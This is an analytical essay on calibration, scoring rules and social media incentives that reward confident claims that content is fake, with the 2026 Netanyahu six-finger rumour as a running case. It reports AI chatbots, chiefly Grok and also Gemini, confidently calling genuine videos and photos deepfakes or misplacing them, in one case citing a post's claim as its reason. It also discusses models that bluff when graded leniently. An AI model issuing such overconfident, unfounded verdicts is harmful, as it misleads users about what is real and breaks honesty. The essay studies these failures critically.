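# Incentives for Confident Authenticity Claims Online, and What AI Fact-Checkers Inherit from Them

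## Authenticity claims and calibration

An authenticity claim is a public statement that a piece of content, such as a photograph, video, quotation or news story, is genuine, or that it is fake, altered, miscaptioned or AI-generated. Professional fact-checkers make such claims, as do ordinary social media accounts and, more recently, AI chatbots when users ask them whether something is real. An account can gain attention from a claim whether or not the claim is right. AI developers train their systems partly on what such accounts write, let the systems search it, and adjust the systems based on users' ratings. How much unearned certainty AI systems pick up this way is an open question, and answering it requires some terms from statistics and psychology.

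On March 12, 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave his first press conference since the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The same day, an account on X posted a still from it in which his right hand seemed to have an extra finger. "Humans usually dont have 6 fingers.... AI does," the post's author wrote, and asked whether Netanyahu was "no more". The post drew nearly five million views, according to Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, a report for the news agency AFP. The video was genuine, and Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, traced the still to a gesture 34 seconds into the original footage, where a shadow briefly forms beside a crease in his palm. The frames just before and after show five fingers.

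The post is an exposé, an authenticity claim that its author presents as unmasking a fake or a deception. A verdict is the conclusion of a fact-check, such as true, false, misleading or unproven. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, published a verdict on the rumour the next day, rating it "Pants on Fire", the harshest rating used by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

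Netanyahu's office then released a second video, in which he orders coffee and holds up his hands, and claims about it multiplied. Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled it a deepfake. Chopra reports that one AI detection tool rated it "96.9 percent AI-generated" while other tools suggested the opposite. The human rights organisation WITNESS passed the video to three independent teams of experts, who ran lip-sync, face-swap and motion detectors on it and found no significant evidence of manipulation. These teams had the most evidence but made the most guarded claim, concluding, according to Chowdhury (2026) in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, that the video was very likely authentic.

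### Confidence, accuracy and wording

"Very likely" and "96.9 percent" both express a degree of confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. A well-calibrated fact-checker is correct in nine out of ten verdicts given at 90% confidence. Calibration can be judged only over a series of claims, since a person who claims 90% confidence and is wrong once may still be perfectly calibrated. In an early example from the US Weather Bureau, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained half the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

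Those forecasters were overconfident, in that their stated confidence was higher than their accuracy. Psychologists use the word more loosely, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three meanings: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. For a single verdict of real or fake, the first and third are the same, because being too sure of an answer means overrating one's chance of having got it right. The second can be left aside. Being too sure is also the most persistent of the three in the paper's review. When asked for a range that they are 90% certain contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, people give ranges that contain it less than half the time.

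Readers of a post see only its wording, so they can judge its assertiveness, or how certain it sounds, but not how confident the writer was. Whoever wrote the six-finger post may have been convinced or may have been joking, and nobody scrolling past could tell. A language model's wording can also fail to match its internal confidence, which is roughly the probability it assigns to its answer.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between a model's certainty and how assertive it sounds when fact-checking. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge political statements that PolitiFact had already rated, took an uncertainty score for each judgement, and rescaled the scores against known answers. A second model, which they had trained on human ratings, scored how assertive each written explanation sounded. The rank correlation between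 certainty and assertiveness was 0.3, where 1 would mean that they rose in step and 0 that they were unrelated. In a survey of 467 Americans, the correlation between the model's certainty and the assertiveness people perceived was lower, about 0.15. The survey result deserves less weight because the researchers had generated a softer and a stronger version of every explanation for it, which by design loosens the link between wording and certainty. Neither correlation shows whether the wording is too strong on average. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the distinction between certainty and wording still matters because a developer could correct a model's internal confidence and still ship a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything.

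### Why honest probabilities score best

To compare speakers, one needs a number that takes account of both confidence and outcome. The usual choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. (Brier himself added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double those below.)

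Suppose an account issues 100 verdicts, each at 95% certainty, and 70 are right. The squared error is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 for each correct verdict and (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 for each wrong one. The total is 27.25, so the account's average score is 0.2725. If it had stated 70% certainty every time, the same verdicts would have given it a score of 0.21.

| Stated confidence | Cost of a right verdict | Cost of a wrong verdict | Brier score with 70 of 100 right |
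|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At 95% confidence, the account does worse than if it had put every verdict at 50%. Its verdicts are more accurate than chance, but its overstated confidence more than cancels that advantage.

The table illustrates a general result. If a speaker is right with probability *q* and states a probability of *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The stated probability affects only the first term, a penalty for misstatement that is zero only when *p* equals *q*. In the example, the penalty is 0.25², or 0.0625, which is the whole difference between 0.2725 and 0.21.

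A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define this to mean that a forecaster's expected penalty is smallest only when the forecast is what the forecaster really believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules reward care as well as honesty. If the penalty were the plain gap between probability and outcome, without the squaring, the rule would no longer be proper. The same account's expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70%, 0.32 for stating 95% and 0.30 for claiming total certainty, so it would do best by exaggerating. Brier had this sort of gaming in mind when he designed his score. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but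 himself". That doesn't hold on social media, where views don't depend on the outcome at all.

Calibration alone does not make an account very useful. An account that gives every verdict 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but not much help with any particular video. Another account might also get 70 of 100 verdicts right, but give 50 of them 90% confidence, with 45 right, and the other 50 only 50% confidence, with 25 right. It would be just as well calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.17 rather than 0.21. Lower is better, so the score also rewards telling strong cases from weak ones.

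Authenticity claims are harder to score than weather forecasts. Forecasters learn the next morning whether it rained, but someone has to investigate a disputed video, the investigators can be wrong, and some cases are never resolved. Any score for authenticity claims is therefore only as reliable as the verdicts used to compute it.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort portrait images by eye into real photographs and images generated by Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time. Pavão chose difficult images, so this result doesn't estimate people's accuracy across everything in a feed. But someone with that accuracy who claimed 95% confidence each time would have a Brier score of about 0.42, worse than the 0.25 they would get by stating 50%.

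### Accepting the false, rejecting the true

The Brier score treats all mistakes alike, whereas a fact-checker can go wrong in two directions. One is to accept something false. The other is to reject something true, and calling genuine or accurate content fake or false is a false alarm. The six-finger post was one. (Usage varies. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, apply the term to the opposite mistake, judging false information to be true.)

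Everyone who sorts real from fake has a threshold of suspicion above which they say "fake". Lowering it catches more fakes but produces more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should call a video fake whenever it is more likely fake than real. Someone who thinks a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed fake should wait until the probability passes 75%. A speaker with a low threshold can still be perfectly honest if they state the probability, as in "55% likely to be fake", but shortening that to "FAKE" overstates their confidence.

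Moving the threshold doesn't make anyone better at telling real from fake, so signal detection theory measures the ability and the threshold separately. Sensitivity, *d′*, is computed from the share of fakes a person catches and the share of real items they wrongly flag, and it rises only when the person gets better at separating the two. The criterion, *c*, measures which answer the person leans towards. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts' *d′* rose by 0.36 after training, a clear improvement. The training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught the analysts to say "AI" more often, but their criterion moved only slightly in that direction, by an amount that could be chance.

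Without training, people lean towards disbelief when judging news headlines. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants told true from false rather well, but they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. The difference was small, and about twice as large in studies that showed a picture with the headline, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

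The evidence on images is less clear. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants sorted real images from AI-generated ones, then reported which answer they favoured when they couldn't decide. Depending on the group, 70% to 89% chose "AI-generated". Yet in the test they had recognised about 80% of the real images and only 58% or 40% of the artificial ones, so most of their mistakes were fakes they had accepted as real. People may overestimate how suspicious they are, or they may be suspicious only of the few images they can't decide on. Either way, it would be rash to treat a lean towards "fake" as a fixed human trait that any AI system must pick up.

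How confident a checker should be when it calls a video fake also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 videos from official government accounts are fake, and a checker catches nine of them but also flags 10% of the genuine ones. It raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so its confidence in each alarm should be about 8%. On a feed where half the videos are fake, the same checker's alarms would be right 90% of the time. The analyst Tal Hagin made this point informally, telling Chowdhury that showing a video on an official government account is AI-generated demands a completely different level of proof from showing the same of a random TikTok video.

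### How a chatbot could inherit overconfidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, people compare the model's replies or automatic checks score them, and the developers adjust the model towards replies that do well. When a user asks a question, many chatbots also search the web and add the pages or posts they find to the model's input. The model then writes its answer using both these results and what it learned in training.

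Inheritance means taking over a bias from the surrounding information environment, and each of these stages offers a route for it.

The training-data route works through text prediction. Developers usually train the predictor with the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel list among the strictly proper scoring rules. This score rewards honest probabilities, but they are probabilities about what people write. If nine in ten posts about a clip call it fake, a perfectly calibrated predictor gives "fake" a probability of 90% as the next word, even if the clip is genuine. To show that this happens in practice, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes social media exposés, and find that the model trained without them is better calibrated on authenticity questions before any post-training.

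If the people who rate answers prefer a firm verdict to an equally accurate hedged one, post-training will reward firmness. Evidence of this would be a model whose calibration worsens during post-training and recovers when developers replace the ratings with a score based on whether its answers are true. That would show only that the ratings harm calibration. To show that the model inherited the problem from online incentives, researchers would also need evidence that the raters' preference for certainty comes from the online environment and isn't just how people have always responded to confident speakers.

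The searched-sources route is the easiest to test, because anyone with access to the system can ask the same question with search on and off, or with particular posts removed, and see whether the verdict changes. Some reported cases already look like examples of this route. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* (2026) quotes a Grok reply about the coffee-shop video in which one of the reasons given was that "the original post explicitly calls it advanced unreleased AI". *AI on the frontlines*, from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, reports that Grok's replies wrongly described a genuine image of a bombed school as old for hours, while accepting messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

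These cases are only suggestive. The reason a chatbot gives for an answer may not be what produced it, and Grok's replies in the Netanyahu affair didn't follow the sources in any simple way. On March 13, Grok replied that the hand "clearly shows six fingers", a sure sign of AI. By March 15, fact-checkers' corrections were online and the Northeast Herald had quoted Grok calling the finger a probable optical illusion. That change is consistent with a model following its sources, but Grok also declared the coffee-shop video a deepfake on March 15. A few days later, when Netanyahu appeared on video with the US ambassador, the Indian broadcaster NDTV found some Grok replies that called the footage AI-generated and others that said it wasn't. Simple instability would explain the reversals about as well as bad sources do.

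A rival explanation is that models would be overconfident even without social media. Moore and Healy review studies of excessive certainty in people that go back to the 1970s, long before anyone earned money from views. A model trained only on encyclopedias might still bluff if, for instance, its developers graded it on tests that penalize a wrong guess no more than abstention (declining to give a verdict when the evidence is too weak). A single error rarely shows which explanation is right. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, Gemini and Grok reportedly said that an authentic photograph of graves dug for victims of a strike on a school in Iran was from Turkey or Indonesia. The models may have picked up the wrong location from a false post, or they may have guessed.

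Comparing viral photographs with equally difficult ones that nobody has discussed online could help separate a model's general overconfidence from overconfidence it learned from posts about particular pictures. Suppose a model claims 95% certainty on every photograph, but is right on 70% of the undiscussed ones and 55% of the viral ones. Posts about the undiscussed photographs can't explain the 25-point gap there, since none exist, but a general habit of overclaiming, learned from the web or from raters, could. Exposés of the viral photographs might have added the extra 15 points to their gap, and repeating the test with search turned off would show how much of that came from sources the model had just read.

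## How engagement rewards certainty

Under the Brier score, an account does best by stating its real confidence. Attention can reward overstating it, as a toy model with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an account's verdict on a video has a 60% chance of being right. The post earns 100 units of attention if the account hedges and 130 if it states the same verdict as certain. The units could stand for views, new followers or money.

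As long as errors carry no penalty, a confident claim earns 130 units and a hedged one earns 100, whatever the chance of being right. Someone who is guessing therefore has as much reason to sound certain as a forensic laboratory does. Accuracy begins to matter only when a confident error loses the account more than a hedged error would. If that extra loss is *L* and the account is wrong 40% of the time, a confident claim earns 130 − 0.4*L* on average, which falls below 100 once *L* exceeds 75 units (30 divided by 0.4).

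More generally, if certainty brings a bonus of *b* and an account is right with probability *q*, the account gains by claiming certainty as long as the loss *L* is below *b*/(1 − *q*). For an account that is right 90% of the time, the break-even loss is 300 units. A penalty of 100 would be enough to make the first account hedge, but the more accurate one would still gain by claiming certainty.

The model leaves out a lot, including any difference between the rewards for "fake" and "real" verdicts. It is useful because it splits the incentive into the bonus for certainty and the penalty for a confident error, which researchers can measure separately.

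### Confident advisers find more buyers

People tend to read confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In experiments described by Wake Forest University (2001), two advisers predicted whether stocks would go up. Both were right about the same number of stocks, but most participants judged the one who expressed more confidence to be more knowledgeable.

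If listeners reward confidence, advisers who compete for listeners have a reason to exaggerate it. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested this in three experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. Advisers competed with other sellers in the first experiment, and each had a single customer and no rivals in the second. They were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. In the third experiment, competition still drove advisers to overconfidence even though they varied in quality, which might have made customers choosier.

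Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* quotes a description of Moore's work by Peter Aldhous of *New Scientist*. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave more and more precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when guessers could only take or leave one person's advice. In later rounds, guessers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but this effect was weaker than their preference for confidence.

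A disputed video on X creates a roughly similar market. Dozens of accounts offer verdicts within the hour, and readers see how sure each one sounds long before anyone knows who was right. The problem is probably worse on X, because Moore's guessers had a reason to care about accuracy: they earned money for correct answers. People scrolling through a feed lose nothing by repeating a wrong verdict, and may enjoy it more than the right one.

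### Certainty and reach online

Of the claims studied in field data, sports predictions are the most like authenticity claims, because each one turns out right or wrong in public. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, collected over a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and extracted 1.6 million predictions. They counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another as confident and one that it would "beat" the other as not confident, then compared accounts' followings. Among professional pundits, consistent confidence went with almost 17% more popularity and a perfect record with only 3.5% more. For amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%. Amateurs have no television network telling them to sound bold, so Smith and Wooten conclude that audiences themselves want confidence.

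The comparison probably understates how much followers value accuracy. The well-known accounts that Smith and Wooten list made between 9 and 39 predictions each, and a record over nine baseball games is mostly luck. Followers could hardly have rewarded a skill that the data barely capture. A large following may also make pundits bolder, rather than boldness attracting followers. Still, accuracy and popularity were only weakly related, even though these followers could see every result.

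Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model trained on human ratings to score the uncertainty of 2.16 million tweets about scientific findings from 1 to 7. Because many users had posted more than once, the researchers could compare each user's hedged tweets with their firmer ones, which removes differences in fame or following. A tweet one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more uncertain than the user's average received about 4% fewer retweets. Users who generally hedged more received about 10% fewer retweets than users who hedged less, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

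Even the 4% is a correlation, and scientists may hedge more when a finding is dull. Stavrova and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 292 people. They had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of ten messages. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic works or "suggests" that it "might potentially" work. Participants were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the uncertain versions, which psychologists would call a small effect, and trusted them 0.39 standard deviations less. The wording caused these differences, but the experiment measured what people said they would share, not what they shared. The two versions were also extreme, and comparing them doesn't show whether the strong wording attracted readers or the double hedge put them off.

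A study of newspaper comments suggests that readers penalise hedging more than they reward certainty. Evans, Stavrova and colleagues (2021), in *Expressions of Doubt in Online News Discussions*, analysed 1.9 million comments on the *New York Times* website, scoring each for tentative words such as "maybe" and words expressing certainty such as "always". Comments one standard deviation higher in doubt received 4.8% to 7.0% fewer recommendations from other readers, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. When they analysed the two kinds of words separately, the penalty for tentative words was more than four times the reward for certain ones. If the same holds for authenticity claims, an account gains more by deleting "probably" from "this is probably fake" than by changing "this is fake" to "this is absolutely, undeniably fake". The penalty for doubt was smaller under political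 articles (5.4%) than under others (7.5%), so it may also be smaller for the many disputed videos that are political.

Readers respond to certainty even when there is no factual question to settle. In *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media*, Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021) found that companies' posts on Facebook and Twitter drew more likes, comments and shares when they contained words such as "always", "everything" and "forever". In two controlled experiments, such wording raised engagement by making the brand seem more powerful. Readers don't take "always" in an advertisement as a prediction that might fail, so this part of the engagement gain doesn't come from mistaking confidence for knowledge.

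These studies provide little evidence about whether the confident posts were accurate. *The Confidence–Quality Mismatch*, a preprint covering over 20 million posts on eight platforms, addresses that question by examining the news sites that posts link to. Posts with more confident wording were more likely to link to low-quality sites that spread misinformation, and they also received more engagement. The association with low-quality sites remained after the researchers controlled for each user's baseline, toxic language and political lean. Both findings are associations, so they don't establish that anyone writes more confidently to promote weak material. But readers who treat confident wording in their feeds as a sign of quality will, on average, be misled.

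Low-quality news also draws more engagement, though the study that found this did not measure confidence. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) examined every post linking to a news site on seven platforms in January 2024, more than 10 million posts, and graded the sites using pooled ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. When they compared posts by the same user, links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones. The pattern held on all seven platforms, both left-leaning and right-leaning, including Mastodon, which does not rank posts by engagement. Ranking algorithms therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users prefer such posts.

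A 7% advantage per post is a modest incentive for someone who posts for attention, and the advantage in views seems to be smaller still. On X, the only platform with data on views, quality was related to views only a fifth as strongly as to engagement. High-quality news also got far more total engagement, because people shared much more of it. The result also concerns the reputation of whole websites, not the accuracy of individual stories, and a disreputable site can publish a true story.

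### When uncertainty draws more attention

In two studies of X, however, posts that expressed uncertainty received more engagement. Soufan (2026), in *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse*, compared 16,695 Arabic tweets about Lebanon. Tweets with at least one marker of uncertainty received 82% more replies, 65% more retweets and 47% more likes than the rest. After adjustment for length, links and whether the account was verified, their total engagement was about 25% higher. In *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X* (2026), Soufan repeated the comparison on 2,258 English posts about the Federal Reserve, inflation and US politics. Uncertain posts again received 82% more replies, but only 13% more reposts and 3% more likes. After adjustment, they received about 13% more replies.

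The English results can easily be reconciled with the studies of retweets and recommendations. A reply takes effort and often means that the reader has something to add or dispute, while a repost passes the message on, so people may well reply to doubtful posts and repost confident ones. Soufan also defines uncertainty differently from the other researchers, counting questions and rumour markers such as "reportedly" as well as hedges. The question "Is this video real?" invites an answer more directly than the hedge "this video may be real". People can also use a question to make an accusation, as someone did in the six-finger post by asking whether Netanyahu was "no more". Such a post is uncertain by Soufan's definition, even though it is not carefully calibrated.

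The Arabic results are harder to reconcile with the others, because uncertain tweets got more engagement on every measure, but they rest on weaker comparisons. Stavrova and colleagues compared tweets by the same user, while Soufan compared tweets by different users without adjusting for how many followers they had. Also, when a native speaker checked a sample of the Arabic classifier's labels, fewer than half of the tweets marked as uncertain really were. Soufan argues that such errors blur the difference and make the estimate conservative. That would be true if the errors were random, but they were concentrated in particular kinds of writing, notably narrative news updates. If news updates from Lebanon attract more engagement for other reasons, the errors could have inflated the result.

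The evidence supports a bonus for certainty in reposts and recommendations, usually a few per cent for ordinary differences in wording, but doesn't settle whether there is one in replies. The toy model's 30% is on the high side. Extrapolating from the Stavrova estimate of 10% fewer retweets per point of uncertainty gives a figure nearer to it. The two versions in the experiment were 1.87 points apart on the uncertainty scale, so the uncertain version would get about 18% fewer retweets, which makes the certain version's advantage about 22%. But one user's tweets typically varied by only 0.39 points, so this extends the trend far beyond most of the data.

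Some research suggests that speakers can state uncertainty without being judged worse for it. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes how Gaertig and Simmons separated how sure an adviser seemed from how certain the advice was, which earlier experiments had mixed. Participants preferred confident advisers to hesitant ones, but they did not penalize uncertain advice, such as a "57 percent chance" that the Chicago Cubs would win, and sometimes rated it more highly. A fact-checker who firmly states that a video is 70% likely to be fake may therefore be judged less harshly than one who says "I'm not sure, but it looks fake". Responses also vary by audience. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident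 ones. Neither result comes from a social media feed, where posts compete for a second or two of attention.

Confidence is often a sign that a judgment is correct. *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 503 and 498 participants, in which people judged the accuracy of news headlines. In both, the more confident people were in a particular judgment, the more likely it was to be correct. But general confidence in one's abilities was associated with worse judgments in the first study, and the pattern was less consistent in the second.

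Confidence indicated accuracy in the study by Banerjee and colleagues but poor quality in *The Confidence–Quality Mismatch*, most likely because people expressed it under different conditions. Banerjee and colleagues asked each participant for a confidence rating, and participants had no audience to win by inflating it. People who post publicly choose whether to speak and how to word their claims, and they know that others are watching. Habitually self-assured people may also post more than their share of the bold claims. If so, the confidence visible in a feed would be partly general self-assurance, which predicts little, and partly performance. This explanation fits both results, but a direct test would have to record people's private confidence and then let them post for an audience.

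Confidence can be informative and still too high, so the finding by Banerjee and colleagues does not mean that their participants were well calibrated. For example, people might be right 70% of the time when they claim 95% confidence and 55% of the time when they claim 60%. The confidence heuristic is a sensible rule in many settings, which is presumably why people rely on it and why others benefit from exploiting it.

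### What a correction costs

The most visible penalty for a wrong post on X is a correction from Community Notes, where users write and rate short notes and an algorithm decides which ones everyone sees beneath the post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that once a note appears, it cuts the post's further reposts by 46.1% and further likes by 44.1%. Over the post's whole life, though, it cuts reposts by only 11.6%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened before the note appeared. Notes that took longer than about 47 hours to appear had almost no effect on reposts.

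Chuai and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, studied Community Notes as a whole and found no evidence that its introduction had significantly reduced engagement with misleading tweets. They too suspect that notes appear too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest. The two findings are compatible because a note can slow the spread of the post it appears on while total engagement stays almost unchanged. Some misleading posts never get a note, and others get one only after most of their audience has seen them.

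These estimates can go into the payoff model if reposts serve as a rough measure of attention. Suppose, generously, that every confident error gets a note that cuts the post's reach by 11.6%. The table below uses the same 60% chance of being right with three sizes of bonus: the 4% that Stavrova and colleagues found for ordinary variation in wording, the 22% from extrapolating their estimate, and the original 30%.

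| Bonus for certainty (units) | Extra loss needed before hedging pays | Extra loss if only confident errors get notes | Extra loss if hedged errors get notes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 55 | 14 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 75 | 15 | 3.5 |

Hedged posts get more engagement than confident ones only in the first row, and only if hedged errors escape correction while at least 83% of confident errors get a note. The last column is so low because notes that affect hedged and confident errors alike reduce engagement with both by the same percentage, so the confident post still gets more. How often hedged errors get notes therefore matters as much as how much a note reduces engagement. A claim that a video "may be AI-generated" is harder to call false than a claim that it is, so hedging may give some protection against notes.

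Authors can also delete a post, and are more likely to do so after a note appears. Deletion stops the post from spreading, but it also removes the correction. People who later visit the account see neither the error nor the note, and the author keeps any followers the post attracted.

X also pays some users for their posts. When it began sharing advertising revenue in July 2023, it paid for advertisements that appeared among the replies to a post, so posts that started arguments could earn well. In October 2024 it announced that it would instead pay according to engagement from its paying subscribers. Neither method depends on whether a post is accurate. The main exception dates from October 2023, when Elon Musk, the owner of X, announced that posts corrected by Community Notes would earn no share of the revenue. He said the aim was to encourage accuracy over sensationalism.

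Losing all the revenue from a post is a much heavier penalty than losing 11.6% of its reach. In the toy model, if the units are money and hedged errors never get notes, hedging earns more once notes catch about 58% of confident errors (30 divided by 0.4 × 130). If notes catch hedged errors just as often, however, certainty earns more at any rate of correction, because forfeiture reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. The rule gives authors a reason to be right, but it doesn't reward them for admitting doubt. To do so, the penalty would have to grow with the confidence of the claim, as it does in the Brier score and in some proposals for paying fact-checkers. The rule also affects only revenue, so it doesn't deter an author who posts for followers or a political cause and has no revenue to lose.

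### Whether reputation punishes overconfidence

An account that posts every day risks more than the reach of a single post when it makes a confident error. Suppose it has 1,000 posts ahead of it, each worth 130 units. The 75 units needed to make hedging the better strategy are less than 0.06% of that total, so permanently losing even one follower in 1,700 over a confident error would be enough. The risk to reputation could therefore, in principle, discourage confident errors where notes can't. But the bonus for boldness grows in the same way, because a bold post that goes viral brings in new followers who stay for the next 1,000 posts.

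In the laboratory, people do punish overconfidence once they see the error. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in which 48 students read versions of a witness's testimony. Jurors usually find confident witnesses more believable, but these students judged a confident witness who had made a mistake to be the least reliable. Evans and colleagues reviewed this and later work and concluded that confidence helps with first impressions, but that people who can see an adviser's past performance prefer one whose confidence matches it.

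The buyers in Moore's experiment could also see past errors, and still favoured confidence. One difference is that the students were shown a single error, in testimony they were there to evaluate, while the buyers had to keep track of four advisers over eight rounds. Readers of a feed are in a worse position than either group. They see an account's claims days apart, among hundreds of other posts, and a correction under one post doesn't appear under the author's next one. Many will have seen the claim before any note was added. These readers form first impressions over and over, which is when confidence does best.

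Tenney and colleagues (2019) also found that the punishment for overconfidence depends on how people express it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* they compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it nonverbally. Both kinds of overconfidence helped at first. After participants learned how well each person had performed, they thought less of the verbally overconfident than of the cautious, but they still preferred the nonverbally overconfident. The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability, since a confident manner can't be quoted as a statement can. The advantage disappeared when the nonverbal confidence was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out false.

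Text posts have no posture or tone of voice, but insinuation may serve the same purpose. Fact-checkers could disprove the claim about a sixth finger, but the poster could always reply that they had only been asking whether Netanyahu was dead.

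## Why calling something fake pays better than confirming it

In the toy model so far, verdicts of "fake" and "real" earn the same reward. In a feed, "fake" is usually worth more, because most readers already assume that most pictures are genuine, and confirming this tells them little. Information theory measures how surprising a message is in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If readers think a newspaper photograph is 99% likely to be genuine, the news that it is genuine carries about 0.0145 bits, while the news that it is fake carries about 6.6, more than 450 times as much.

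Suppose an account gains 100 units of attention for calling a video fake and 20 for calling it real, and loses 100 for an error in either direction. If it thinks the chance of a fake is *p*, it can expect 100 − 100(1 − *p*) units from saying "fake" and 20 − 100*p* from saying "real". Saying "fake" earns more on average whenever *p* exceeds 10%. With equal rewards, the threshold would be 50%. If the account loses 80 units or less for an error, saying "fake" earns at least as much on average as saying "real" for every video, even one that is almost certainly genuine.

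While the bonus for certainty inflates an account's stated confidence, this extra reward for unmasking lowers its threshold of suspicion.

In March 2026, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute called a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran "manufactured" and "fabricated". Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, a newsletter about online deception, explain that the account had run forensic tools on screenshots of the newspaper's Instagram post, including error level analysis, which looks for areas of an image whose compression differs from the rest. Taking a screenshot changes the compression, so the test revealed almost nothing about the original. The first post drew over 600,000 views. If the account had tested the original file and found nothing wrong, it would have had very little to post. The *Times* replied that the analysis misrepresented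 ordinary compression, and the account deleted the accusations.

Silverman blames "engagement incentives" for the episode, though the account's owners may simply have believed their results. One case can't show how much further accusations generally spread than confirmations. To measure that, someone would have to publish matched posts of both kinds about the same pictures and compare their reach.

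### Professional fact-checkers publish few true verdicts

The lean towards "false" is easier to measure among professional fact-checkers, who keep archives of their verdicts. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) covers 22,349 articles that PolitiFact and Snopes published between January 2016 and August 2022. PolitiFact rated the claim True or Mostly True in 11% of its articles, and Snopes did so in 29%.

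Such low shares could mean that fact-checkers are harsh or that they pick doubtful claims. The evidence points to the second explanation. Lee and colleagues found 749 Snopes articles about claims that PolitiFact had also checked, and once they allowed for differences in rating scales, focus and timing, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. Two sites that agree about the same claims, yet differ by a factor of 2.6 in their share of true verdicts, are probably choosing different claims. (The overlap covers only about 6% of Snopes's articles, and these may be the easier cases.)

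Both sites publish a larger share of true verdicts than most fact-checkers. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, calculated the shares for 39 organisations from FACTors, a dataset of fact-checks published between 1995 and 2025. Of about 116,000 claims, 8% were rated true, or 11% including Mostly True. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The overall share of true verdicts fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. New organisations joining the dataset explain part of that drop, but the share also fell to 7% among those already active by 2018.

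The exception is Wisconsin Watch, a newsroom that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no. FACTors classifies 73.7% of Wisconsin Watch's checks as true. One newsroom is weak evidence about the others, but its record suggests that how an organisation finds claims can greatly affect its share of true verdicts.

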